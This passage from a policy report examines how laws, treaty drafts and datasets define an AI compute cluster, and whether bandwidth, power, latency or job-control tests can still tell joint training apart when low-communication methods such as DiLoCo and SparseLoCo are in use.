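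A capacity test strict enough to include this traffic would include nearly every connection between data centers. The purpose test can work better, but only if "training traffic" covers model copies and attempts at tasks as well as gradients. It then has to exclude traffic to and from sites that run a chatbot, which looks similar because those sites also receive new versions of the model and the developer may later train on their conversations.

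Unlike the chatbot site, which the learner could do without, the sampler is part of the training loop. The learner needs recent attempts from something close to the current model, and it will soon run out of useful work if they stop arriving. This dependence operates over minutes, whereas copies that combine gradients wait for each other every few seconds.

Hardware gives a verifier few clues about which kind of site it is inspecting. Google designed another chip, the TPU 8i, both for generating samples after pre-training and for serving users. Some machines in the loop have no accelerators. NVIDIA sells a rack of ordinary processors that can run more than 22,500 simulated environments at once, where models attempt tasks and software tests the results. Lockwood says that storage and ordinary processors at Fairwater occupy a separate building beside the GPUs and process data for training.

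The sampler's network links seem a poor reason to count it as part of the cluster, because the same reasoning would also bring in chatbot sites and processor racks. A rule about the total computation behind a model could still add the sampler's work to the learner's.

### Switches that change the map

Even a complete list of cables and switches may not show which network each one belongs to. NVIDIA sells racks of switches for both training and front-end traffic, and operators can move its Ethernet equipment between scale-out and scale-across. On the front end of its eight-GPU design, software separates storage from management traffic on the same physical network. A shared switch may therefore belong to several networks at once, and only its settings distinguish them.

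Optical circuit switches cause a different problem because they let an operator change which machines connect without moving a cable. They direct light from one fiber to another without reading the data it carries. Google uses them in its TPU 8i pods to link 36 groups of 32 chips, for a total of 1,152, of which at most 1,024 are active. The other 128 are presumably spares, and an attestation would have to specify whether the cluster includes them.

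The purpose test depends on the switch's current settings, while the capacity test covers every connection the switch could make, even if most of them cannot exist at the same time. The switch could attest only which ports it has joined, because it does not read the addresses in the traffic. The devices at both ends would have to confirm which device they reached. Yin named optical circuit switching among the technologies that could help Microsoft build larger distributed systems, so this uncertainty could extend from the pod to links between sites.

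The capacity and purpose tests are more useful together. The capacity test can identify the links an operator has to account for, and evidence about purpose can then show which of them connect accelerators for training.

| Network | Bandwidth per accelerator | Purpose test | Capacity test | What the boundary encloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | 12 Tb/s each way (Rubin); 19.2 Tb/s (TPU 8t) | Counts | Counts | A rack of 72 GPUs or a pod of 9,600 TPUs |
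| Scale-out | 1.6 Tb/s each way (Rubin); 0.4 Tb/s (TPU 8t) | Counts | Counts | A building or campus |
| Scale-across | About 2.3 Gb/s if 60,000 GPUs share WhiteFiber's link | Counts if the operator sets it up for joint training | Counts if the whole link can carry the model's gradients in time | Several campuses, perhaps a company's fleet |
| Front-end | 0.1 to 0.2 Tb/s (Rubin) | Usually doesn't count; Google's does when it joins sites for training | Often counts | Storage, users and machines that never train together |

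## How have laws, draft treaties and datasets defined a cluster?

The US government's first legal definition of an AI cluster combined location with network speed. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make owners of large clusters report each cluster's location and computing power. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any cluster whose machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" (Federal Register, 2023). The cluster also had to have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

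This wording doesn't specify whether a "datacenter" is a building or a campus. Meta's cluster of 129,000 H100s, in five adjacent buildings, has a capacity of about 1.3 × 10^20 operations per second. That is over the threshold if the five buildings count as one datacenter, but if each building counts separately, Meta has five clusters averaging about 2.6 × 10^19 and does not have to report any of them.

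The capacity condition is also incomplete because it doesn't specify the numerical precision at which to count operations. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and twice as many at 8 bits, which some developers also use for training. Reaching 10^20 operations per second therefore takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, but only about 50,500 at 8 bits. Each campus in the two-campus example has 60,000, so an official would have expected a report on each campus if counting at 8 bits, but none if counting at 16 bits.

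The order used the same definition in its plan to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models. Until Commerce chose another test, a model counted only if its training needed more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster of this kind. A customer could therefore have avoided the cloud rule by splitting the work between two datacenters, each below 10^20 operations per second. The order's separate reporting rule for model developers did not have this gap, because it applied whatever hardware they used.

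President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### Commerce drops co-location

By then, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had proposed a different definition in a September 2024 draft rule (Federal Register, 2024). The draft covered machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s", again with a capacity above 10^20, but no longer required them to be in one datacenter. BIS gave no reason for either change.

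The proposal was more careful about how to count operations. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. It also excluded sparsity, a shortcut in which a chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation, which can double the speed listed on its specification sheet. But it didn't choose between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

Owners would have had to report every quarter, including on clusters they planned to acquire within six months. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. No final rule appears to have followed. The proposal cited both the order and the Defense Production Act, so revoking the order removed only part of its legal basis.

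SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, also defined a cluster without requiring its machines to share a site, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. The definition used the order's figures of 100 gigabits per second and 10^20 operations. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

The Commerce proposal doesn't define "data center networking", a phrase that matters much more without a co-location requirement. In the proposal's introduction, BIS wrote only "networking". An operator with two campuses could argue that a carrier's fiber between cities isn't data center networking, even if it constantly carries gradients.

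### "Transitively connected" as a graph

All three wordings rely on the word "transitively". If machine A connects to B, and B connects to C, then A and C count as connected even without a direct link.

This idea has a standard form in graph theory. Each machine is a point, and an edge joins two points whenever the link between those machines is faster than a threshold τ. A machine and all the others it can reach along edges form a connected component, so each machine belongs to exactly one component. If machine v can perform c(v) operations per second, the capacity of a component K is the sum of c(v) over all the machines in K, and the rule applies if that sum exceeds 10^20.

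The legal texts refer only to "a set of machines", so a smaller connected set inside the component would also fit. This makes no difference to the threshold, because adding machines never reduces the total, so if any connected set meets the threshold, the whole component does too.

Raising the bandwidth threshold τ from 100 to 300 gigabits per second could only have made clusters smaller, because a higher threshold only removes edges. Dropping the co-location requirement allowed edges between sites, so it could only have made clusters larger.

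The definition still needs to specify the graph's points and edges. Most cables run from a server to a switch, so a graph with only servers as points would have few edges. The switches need to be points as well, with a capacity of zero. It is also unclear whether a link's speed should be measured for each port or added up across a server's ports. NVIDIA's older A100 servers typically have eight 200-gigabit ports for training traffic. The Commerce proposal counts only connections above 300 gigabits per second, so each server would be a separate cluster if ports were measured individually. If the ports were added together, each server would have 1,600 gigabits per second, and a hall full of these servers would be one cluster.

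Defining a cluster as a connected component can enclose too much, because a single edge merges two components, whatever their size. Suppose the two example campuses had only one 400-gigabit link between them, which is less than 7 megabits per second for each GPU on a campus. Sending the 2-terabyte gradient would take 40 seconds, four times as long as a whole training step. The campuses could not train the model at their planned speed, but they would still be one component under either threshold.

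If the path could also run through cloud companies' and carriers' fast links between cities, one component could include the machines of several rival developers. It would then be unclear who had to report, because BIS put the duty on whoever acquires, develops or comes into possession of a cluster, and no single company would possess this one.

The graph can also enclose too little, because it can miss a connection that is fast enough for training. Suppose an operator joins two halls with a thousand parallel links of exactly 100 gigabits per second. Together the links could carry the 2-terabyte gradient in 0.16 seconds, but none of them counts as an edge when measured individually. Joint work can also need very little bandwidth. The learner and the sampler in the reinforcement-learning arrangement described earlier exchange about 31 gigabits per second, and low-communication training can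 reduce the traffic between copies of a model.

The relevant quantity for two groups of machines is the total capacity of all the links between them, which graph theorists call the capacity of the cut. This total is small for one slow link and large for a thousand parallel links. A rule based on it would avoid both the single-link and the parallel-link mistakes, but would still need a threshold.

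### A treaty draft with three alternative tests

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligent AI, does add up bandwidth. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of training and track AI chips.

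The draft's unit is the "covered chip cluster". Article II, on the website If Anyone Builds It, defines it as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with a computing capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

- they "are physically co-located";
- the bandwidth between separate hosts adds up to more than 25 gigabits per second;
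- they "are networked to perform workloads together".

The executive order required both co-location and fast links, so an operator could avoid it by failing either condition. Under the treaty draft, an operator would have to fail all three conditions. The draft's limit is also far lower, at 16 H100s, which perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, roughly 1/6,300 of the order's threshold. Two eight-GPU H100 servers are exactly at the limit and are not covered, but three in one building are, as is a single 72-GPU rack of NVIDIA's GB200 chips.

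The draft also accounts for numerical precision by measuring capacity as operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. For an H100, this gives 990 × 16 = 15,840. At 8 bits the chip performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the product stays about the same.

Other parts of the wording are less precise. Read literally, "any set of AI chips" could include 17 unconnected H100s in 17 cities, which would make the three networking conditions unnecessary. It is also unclear whether the bandwidth total applies to a pair of hosts or to the whole group. If it applies to the whole group, 60 machines with ordinary 1-gigabit internet connections would exceed 25 gigabits per second.

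The drafters presumably meant neither, given how they chose the numbers. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), they picked 25 gigabits per second because it is slower than the links inside AI systems but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center. The notes to the draft on If Anyone Builds It explain the limit of 16. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, where the draft's monitoring of training begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where its prohibition begins. In mid-2025, together they cost around $500,000, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident. The drafters considered a limit of eight but expected that even groups of fewer than 100 chips might be quite difficult to find.

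The boundaries between large clusters matter much less when the threshold is this low. Each of the example campuses would need monitoring whether or not the two counted as one cluster. Boundaries matter most for small groups of chips, which an evader could divide to stay below the threshold.

### The memory amendment

MIRI changed the definition in April 2026 because someone could hide thousands of GPUs in nodes of no more than 16 H100-equivalents and train one model across them over the internet. The condition about performing workloads together already made this a violation. But an inspector who found one node would see a small, apparently lawful set of chips, and its owner could deny any connection to the rest.

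The amended definition covers any set of chips with more total computing capacity or accelerator memory than 16 H100s. The memory limit, 16 × 80 = 1,280 gigabytes, is stricter for chips that have more memory for the same speed. NVIDIA's H200, for example, is about as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 16 fit within the old limit but only nine fit within the new one.

Memory also limits what a node can train. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes can hold the data structures needed to train a model with 80 billion parameters. An evader training a larger model would usually have to split each copy of it between nodes, which adds traffic over slow connections.

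MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires five times as many nodes. Both estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to larger scales that nobody has tried. The memory limit forces an evader to use more sites, technicians and purchases, any of which might reveal the operation, but it gives inspectors no new way to tell which nodes work together.

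### Megawatts and cubic feet

Several bills before Congress in 2026 measure data centers by electricity instead. The power supply limits how many chips a data center can run, and the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* reports that power has become the main measure of a data center's scale. Power also suits these bills because many of them respond to worries about electricity and the environment.

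The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Senator Sanders, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed certain other laws. It covers buildings and equipment under common ownership or control that developers use for AI at scale. It also covers those that exceed 20 megawatts and have either high-powered racks or liquid cooling. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Markey, sets the threshold at 50 megawatts and has no ownership test. A third bill, the RECLAIM Act, sets it at 100 megawatts of contracted peak demand. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an executive order from July 2025, applies to a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI.

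The definitions in the Sanders and Markey bills don't mention computing clusters or network speed, but both include "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites". If a fiber link is enough to connect two sites, the example campuses are one data center despite being 1,100 km apart. A court might well decide otherwise, because American judges often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, and "contiguous" and "adjacent" both describe land.

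If fiber did count, the Sanders bill would still treat linked campuses owned by two different companies as separate because of its ownership test, while the Markey bill could treat them as one "group of facilities".

A formula in Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) gives a rough estimate of each example campus's power needs. It multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.82 to include the rest of the computing equipment, and then by a factor for cooling and other overhead, which was about 1.14 for AI data centers in 2023. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 60,000 of them need about 87 megawatts. Each campus is above the thresholds in the Sanders and Markey bills. Neither campus reaches 100 megawatts alone, but together they need about 174. Bills that set thresholds in megawatts therefore have the same aggregation problem as the 10^20 threshold.

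A fixed limit in megawatts also corresponds to more computing power as chips improve. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance per watt of leading AI systems rose 34% a year. At that rate, 100 megawatts would support more than four times as much computing power after five years.

Export regulations contain an even more physical definition. BIS defines a "supercomputer" as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within an envelope of 41,600 cubic feet. At the height of a typical rack, that envelope covers 6,400 square feet of floor, and it can include empty space and adjacent floors. It would hold 400 racks with no gaps between them. With only one server of eight H100s in each, the racks would contain 3,200 H100s, just enough to pass the 32-bit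 test.

An inspector could check this boundary with a tape measure, and leasing a new fiber link would not change it. But the limit is so small that a modern campus could count as several supercomputers, even if they were all working on one model.

### What researchers could observe

Researchers who count clusters face the same choice as legislators but cannot demand documents. Pilz and colleagues, who compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, considered four ways to draw the boundary:

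1. chips in a single building;
2. chips on a single campus;
3. chips within a fixed distance, such as 2 or 5 miles;
4. any system capable of training large models, however far apart its parts are.

They chose the campus rather than the building because some well-connected systems occupy several buildings. They couldn't use a fixed distance because they didn't know exactly where most of the systems were. The functional definition suited their purpose best, but it required information about the networks within and between sites, which public reports almost never provide.

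Pilz and colleagues also had reason not to require proof of a good network, because an owner can upgrade a poorly connected system for roughly 10–20% of its total cost. A definition based on the current network might therefore exclude a system that could soon train a large model.

Even the campus rule was hard to apply. The researchers marked 20 systems as possibly spanning several campuses and 8 more as probably doing so, but elsewhere they report excluding 36 systems for these reasons. The dataset also doesn't show when a developer used several of its supercomputers for one training run. Google and OpenAI had both done this, so the largest entry could be smaller than the largest set of chips used to train a model.

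Epoch AI, which maintains the data, now calls the entries GPU clusters. A cluster must occupy a continuous campus "without significant physical separation", but it doesn't need a high-bandwidth network. If a cluster's performance grows by more than 20%, or its owner replaces most of its chips, Epoch AI records a new cluster. The legal definitions have no rule for change over time. An attestation would need some rule similar to Epoch AI's to specify when an old certificate stops describing the current system.

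The Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that began in 1993, comes closer to a functional definition because it measures each system by running one job, a benchmark called Linpack that solves a very large set of linear equations. With n unknowns, this takes about (2/3)n^3 operations, and the system's speed is that number divided by the running time. Machines that cannot exchange data quickly enough will score badly as a group, regardless of who owns them or where they are.

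The Linpack test is a weak basis for attestation because it measures only the machines that the operator chooses to include. Owners enter the Top500 voluntarily and usually want a high score. Under a reporting threshold they would want a low one, and could leave out half the machines or run the job badly. The result would therefore establish only a minimum size for the system. Linpack also has a different communication pattern from AI training, so good performance on one doesn't guarantee good performance on the other.

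### The two campuses under each definition

The table assumes that one company owns both campuses, that officials count operations at 16 bits, and that the fiber between the campuses has enough 400-gigabit channels to carry the gradients.

| Definition | One unit or two? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Two, because the machines are in separate datacenters | Neither reaches 10^20 |
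| Commerce proposal, 2024 | One if the fiber is "data center networking"; otherwise two | Over the threshold only as one |
| California's SB 1047 | Same as the Commerce proposal | Same |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | One, by bandwidth and by joint work | Covered, as each campus would be alone |
| MIRI's amended draft, 2026 | One, for the same reasons | Covered by both capacity and memory |
| Sanders bill | One only if fiber makes the sites "connected" | Each campus exceeds 20 MW anyway |
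| Markey bill | Same as the Sanders bill | Each campus exceeds 50 MW anyway |
| RECLAIM Act | Depends on whether the two sites' demand counts together | Each is below 100 MW; the pair is above it |
| White House permitting order | Two, if each campus is a facility | Neither exceeds 100 MW |
| BIS "supercomputer" | At least two | Each campus is large enough alone |
| Single building | At least two | Depends on the number of buildings |
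| Campus, as used by Pilz and colleagues and Epoch AI | Two | Two entries in the dataset |
| Fixed distance of 2 or 5 miles | Two | Two entries |
| Ability to train a large model | One | One entry |
| Top500 | One if the operator runs a single job on both | Ranked by the measured speed |

None of these answers would change if the second campus switched from training to serving chatbot users, as long as the chips and fiber stayed in place. The joint-work condition in MIRI's draft might no longer apply, but the bandwidth condition would still make the campuses one cluster. An accurate attestation under any of these definitions therefore wouldn't show a verifier whether the two campuses were training a model together.

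## Can a bandwidth threshold still separate one cluster from two?

The network speeds in these definitions (25, 100 and 300 gigabits per second) can separate clusters only if joint training needs faster links. The usual way of training across two sites does need them, but newer methods exchange results less often and in compressed form, which can bring the traffic below all three thresholds.

### How much two sites must send

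Suppose each of two sites holds a full copy of a model with P parameters. Each site first combines the gradients of its own accelerators, so that only one set of numbers has to cross the long link. Verda's *Datacenter-as-a-Computer (DaaC) and the Path to Global-DaaC for LLM Training* calls this hierarchical all-reduce. If the sites send b bits per parameter, exchange results every H steps and take T seconds per step, the average traffic in each direction is:

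P × b / (H × T)

For the two hypothetical campuses, which exchange 16-bit gradients after every step, this gives the 1,600 gigabits per second calculated earlier, more than five times the highest threshold. If they exchanged results every 100 steps instead, the average would be 16 gigabits per second, below the lowest threshold.

Adding chips raises the traffic only if it shortens the training steps, and an operator can keep the steps from getting shorter by using a larger batch for each one.

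The average can be misleading because the legal thresholds apply to a link's speed rather than the traffic on it. After 100 steps, or 1,000 seconds, each campus has 2 terabytes to send at once. Over a 25-gigabit-per-second link, this takes 640 seconds, and accelerators that wait for it to finish are idle 39% of the time. To keep the pause to 5% of the computing time, the campuses would need 320 gigabits per second, which is above all three thresholds. They would have to exchange results less often than every 100 steps, compress what they send, or keep computing during the transfer to get this run under the thresholds efficiently.

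### Fewer exchanges

The oldest of these methods is local SGD (stochastic gradient descent). Each copy of the model trains alone for H steps, and then the copies average their parameters to undo the drift between them. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to at least 1993.

A Google DeepMind team adapted it to language models in 2023 and called the result DiLoCo, for distributed low-communication training. DiLoCo treats the distance that each copy has moved as if it were a gradient. If θ is the set of parameters that the copies shared after the last exchange, and θ_m is what copy m has reached after H steps alone, the "outer gradient" is the average of the differences:

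Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ_1) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

A second optimizer then uses Δ to update θ, and every copy starts the next round from the result. This optimizer has momentum, so it carries part of its previous updates into the next one. Without momentum, and with a step size of 1, the method would be plain averaging, which produces noticeably worse models.

In the original tests, eight workers trained models of up to 400 million parameters and exchanged results every 500 steps. The models did about as well as ones trained synchronously, with 500 times less communication. The same interval would reduce average traffic between the two campuses to 3.2 gigabits per second.

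Streaming DiLoCo (2025) reduces the bursts by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging them at different times while the accelerators keep working. The updated fragments arrive a few steps late, which has little effect on quality if the delay is short. With 100 equal fragments, the campuses would send 20 gigabytes every step instead of 2 terabytes every 100 steps, and a link of 16 gigabits per second would be just fast enough.

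In both methods, every copy must still wait for the slowest one. Decoupled DiLoCo removes that dependence. Each group of accelerators, called a learner, trains at its own speed and sends fragments to a central synchronizer that runs on ordinary processors. The synchronizer updates a fragment once a minimum number of learners have reported. In most of the experiments that number was one, with a short grace period for the others. If a learner breaks down, the rest continue without it, and it catches up later.

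This flexibility seems to reduce quality only a little, at least for small models. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters on eight learners, and each size matched ordinary data-parallel training. On text benchmarks, the 2-billion-parameter model was slightly worse after 26 billion tokens (54.4 against 55.1) and slightly better after 1.3 trillion (64.9 against 64.5). Quality fell a little with 16 learners instead of eight.

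### Fewer bits

The other way to reduce traffic is to send fewer bits per parameter. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues compressed the outer gradients of a 2-billion-parameter model from 16 bits to 4, the model's error on held-out text rose by only 0.09%. The error rose by 32% at 2 bits and by 83% at 1 bit, so simple rounding stops working somewhere below 4 bits.

SparseLoCo, the method behind the largest experiment so far over the internet, goes much further by leaving most of the numbers out. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how it works:

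1. After 30 steps alone, each participant calculates how far every parameter has moved.
2. It divides these numbers into blocks of 4,096 and keeps only the 64 largest in each block.
3. It rounds each of the 64 to 2 bits and adds 12 bits to record its position in the block.
4. It stores whatever it did not send and adds most of it to the next round's numbers.

Each block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, or about 0.22 bits per parameter. That is 146 times less than sending every number at 32 bits. Step 4 lets a small change that keeps pointing in the same direction build up until it is large enough to send.

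The table applies these settings to the two campuses. It assumes that the methods would work at this size, which nobody has shown.

| Exchange | Bits per parameter | Average traffic each way | Thresholds exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 16 | 1,600 Gb/s | 25, 100 and 300 |
| Every step, compressed | 4 | 400 Gb/s | 25, 100 and 300 |
| Every 24 steps, as in the Decoupled DiLoCo tests, compressed | 4 | 17 Gb/s | None |
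| Every 100 steps | 16 | 16 Gb/s | None |
| Every 500 steps, as in the original DiLoCo tests | 16 | 3.2 Gb/s | None |
| Every 30 steps, as in Covenant-72B | 0.22 | 0.73 Gb/s | None |

The last row is about 2,200 times lower than the first, and less than some households' internet connections can carry.

### What developers have trained this way

Google DeepMind used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to Douillard (2026) in *Decoupled DiLoCo*. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization. In a separate simulation with eight data centers, ordinary data parallelism needed 198 gigabits per second and Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84. Because the simulated model was small, even ordinary data parallelism needed less than the Commerce proposal's 300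 gigabits per second.

Covenant-72B was a more open experiment that anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs could join. A blockchain-based system checked and rewarded contributions. Each round had at most 20 contributing participants, with an average of 16.9, and at least 70 took part at some point. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the GPUs were busy 94.5% of the time.

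Lidin and colleagues report that each node was limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. This is hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds, because one participant's update is about 2 gigabytes and downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take 10 minutes. The figures would fit if the limit applied to each GPU, which would give a participant with eight GPUs about 4 gigabits per second. Either way, the connections were far slower than 25 gigabits per second.

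The finished model was about as good as Meta's 2023 model, LLaMA-2-70B. It scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.1 against 65.6), but lower on HellaSwag, which tests common sense (80.6 against 84.3). LLaMA-2-70B had trained on nearly twice as many tokens, and the two models used different data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the slow connections reduced the model's quality.

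The company Core Automation has trained a mixture-of-experts model of about 32 billion parameters at sites some 9,000 miles (14,500 km) apart. The link between them ran at 25 gigabits per second, which meets but does not exceed the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Sending all the parameters once at 16 bits each would take about 20 seconds over that link. That is too slow to do at every step, but easily done if the sites exchange results every few minutes.

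All of these runs are far below frontier scale. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10^23 operations. By Epoch AI's figures, Grok 4, the largest run as of October 2025, used about 5 × 10^26, about a thousand times as many. The model sizes are closer. NVIDIA's *GB300 NVL72* lists the release of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, 33 times as many as Covenant-72B and 75 times as many as Core Automation's model.

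The best-controlled evidence comes from still smaller runs. The largest direct comparison of Decoupled DiLoCo with ordinary training, measured by computation, used about 3 × 10^22 operations per run to train a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that their method compared better with ordinary training as models grew, but a trend between 2 and 9 billion parameters is a weak basis for predictions about models with trillions.

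Developers with nothing to hide also have little reason to use such slow links. Fiber is cheap next to GPUs, and Microsoft and WhiteFiber have both built connections thousands of times faster than 25 gigabits per second. A threshold would therefore still catch most of today's commercial networks between sites. But operators who wanted to stay below it would have a reason to switch methods, and the experiments suggest they could do so with a modest penalty, at least for moderately sized models.

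### Bandwidth across a cut

A rule could instead use the total bandwidth of all the links between two groups of machines. A verifier could look for the division of the machines into two groups that makes this total smallest. If even that division leaves enough bandwidth for training traffic, the machines would count as one cluster. Both groups would need a minimum size, because otherwise the smallest total would often come from separating a single server from the rest.

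The threshold is hard to set. At 300 gigabits per second, the rule misses every low-communication method in the table. To catch the Covenant-72B settings, the threshold would have to be below 0.73 gigabits per second, and the rule would then count almost any two data centers as one cluster. By the earlier figures for reinforcement learning, a campus of 60,000 GPUs that only served a chatbot would produce about 4 gigabits of text per second. Serving a model could therefore need more outgoing bandwidth than helping to train one.

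The cut also has to include indirect routes. Covenant-72B's participants never connected to one another directly. They uploaded their updates to storage run by Cloudflare, and the others downloaded them from there. In Decoupled DiLoCo, learners normally communicate only through the synchronizer's ordinary processors. A rule that counted only direct links between accelerators would exclude both routes.

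Network cards could sign a statement of their port speeds. But the total bandwidth across a cut is only as reliable as the list of links crossing it, so this test depends on a claim that the list is complete.

### Distance and timing

Latency is attractive to a verifier because no signal can travel faster than light. A device that returns a signed answer within 0.9 milliseconds is at most 90 km away by fiber.

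This helps only an operator who wants to prove that two sites are close together. Under a reporting threshold, operators would usually prefer their sites to look separate, which they can achieve by adding a delay. Latency also has little to do with whether sites train together. A one-millisecond round-trip limit would group WhiteFiber's two data centers with the machines of unrelated companies nearby, but it would separate the two hypothetical campuses, even though their one-way delay of 5.5 milliseconds is a tiny part of a 10-second step. Low-communication methods tolerate much longer delays.

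The frequency of exchange is a closer measure of coupling than bandwidth, since it shows how long one site can work without data from the other. A threshold of one minute would count campuses that combine gradients at every step as one cluster. It would miss INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet, whose participants trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges. It might also group data centers that only keep copies of the same database.

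Network cards could count the bytes they send each second and sign the record. In the example with an exchange every 100 steps, DiLoCo would show up as a burst of 2 terabytes about every 17 minutes. Streaming DiLoCo would instead produce a steady flow, though each fragment would still cross the link only once every 100 steps. If the traffic is encrypted, a byte count can't distinguish this steady flow from a backup. Kryś, Sharma and Egan add in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that operators could delay an exchange by several steps to hide the pattern.

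### One model or one scheduler

Another test is whether the sites share a model. In synchronous training, every copy has the same parameters after each step. Trusted software at each site could therefore sign a hash of the parameters, and the verifier would check that the hashes match. Current GPU attestation covers firmware rather than parameters, so someone would have to build this.

A rule that counted sites as one cluster whenever their parameter hashes matched would include sites that aren't training together. Data centers serving the same chatbot hold identical parameters, as do companies that download the same open model. The rule would also have to require that the parameters keep changing and that each site's changes depend on the other's.

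It would also miss a growing number of methods. DiLoCo's copies match only immediately after an exchange. Pluralis' *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes a variant in which each worker averages its parameters with those of only a few others at a time, so the copies stay close but need never be identical. A hash shows only whether two sets of numbers are equal, so the verifier would need another way to measure how similar the copies are.

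In some systems, each site holds a different part of the model. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, give each participant a different group of layers. They also transform the parameters regularly, which leaves the model's output unchanged but makes pieces saved at different times incompatible. This is meant to stop participants from stealing the model, but it would also stop a verifier from reassembling the model from pieces collected one by one. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, give each block of layers its own training objective, so the blocks don't exchange gradients during training. So far they have shown this only for small language models.

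A test based on common job control avoids these technical details. Under this test, two sites are one cluster if one scheduler assigns work to both or one program directs the run. This fits how some companies sell their systems. Lagonsin reports that WhiteFiber presents its two data centers to customers as one logical cluster, and WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) describes shared storage for both.

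A cloud company's scheduler, however, may manage machines for thousands of customers running unrelated jobs. An operator could also split a run between two schedulers that follow the same timetable. Covenant-72B is a harder case. Its participants owned their machines and could leave when they liked, but shared software chose whose work to include. Kryś and colleagues use "decentralised" only for training that communities carry out without a central coordinator, and "distributed" for training that one organization directs at several sites. A rule based on job control suits distributed training much better.

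A server could attest that it runs a particular scheduler and sign a list of the machines it controls, but it could not rule out another scheduler directing the same run from somewhere else.

A cluster's membership may also change from day to day under any of these tests. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a run with four permanent learners that added up to 12 more whenever computing power was free, which cut training time by 38%. They also mixed two generations of Google's chips in one run. An operator could use spare machines at a different site each night, and an attestation made in the afternoon would not cover them.

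### Building the boundary instead

A treaty could avoid much of this by requiring separation rather than detecting connections. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into pods with fast links inside and very slow links to the outside. In their example, a pod of 128 chips has enough external bandwidth to send and receive text but not gradients. They think this would need only small changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but would not have to see any code.

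Kulp and colleagues (2024) proposed fixed sets, in which each chip can communicate at high speed only with a predetermined group of others. A fixed set would make completeness easier to attest, because its chips could not communicate at high speed with any chip added later. But the servers that house the chips still need a connection for users and data. Gradients could travel over that connection, so it would need a bandwidth limit too.

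To see how tight such a limit could be, suppose each of the 128 chips produces 2,000 tokens per second at 4 bytes each, as in the earlier estimates. The pod then needs about 8 megabits per second for its output. Now suppose it secretly helps to train a 100-billion-parameter model with 10-second steps.

| Exchange with other pods | Outgoing traffic | Compared with serving text |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, every step | 160 Gb/s | 20,000 times |
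| 16 bits, every 100 steps | 1.6 Gb/s | 200 times |
| 4 bits, every 100 steps | 400 Mb/s | 50 times |
| 0.22 bits, every 30 steps | 73 Mb/s | 9 times |

The bandwidth limit could be a thousand times what the pod needs for text and still block the gradients from ordinary training, but that margin shrinks to a factor of nine with the Covenant-72B settings. An evader could eliminate it by exchanging results every 300 steps instead of every 30, although Lidin and colleagues say longer gaps make the model worse.

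Pods still have some advantages for the verifier. In Covenant-72B, each participant downloaded everyone else's updates, so with 100 pods, each pod's incoming traffic would be 99 times its outgoing traffic. A server outside the pods could add the updates together first, but each pod would have sent changes to different parameters, so the sum would be much less sparse than a single update and take more bits to send. A strict limit on incoming traffic might therefore work better than one on outgoing traffic. It would be inconvenient for honest operators, since loading a new 100-billion-parameter model at 16 megabits per second would take more than a day.

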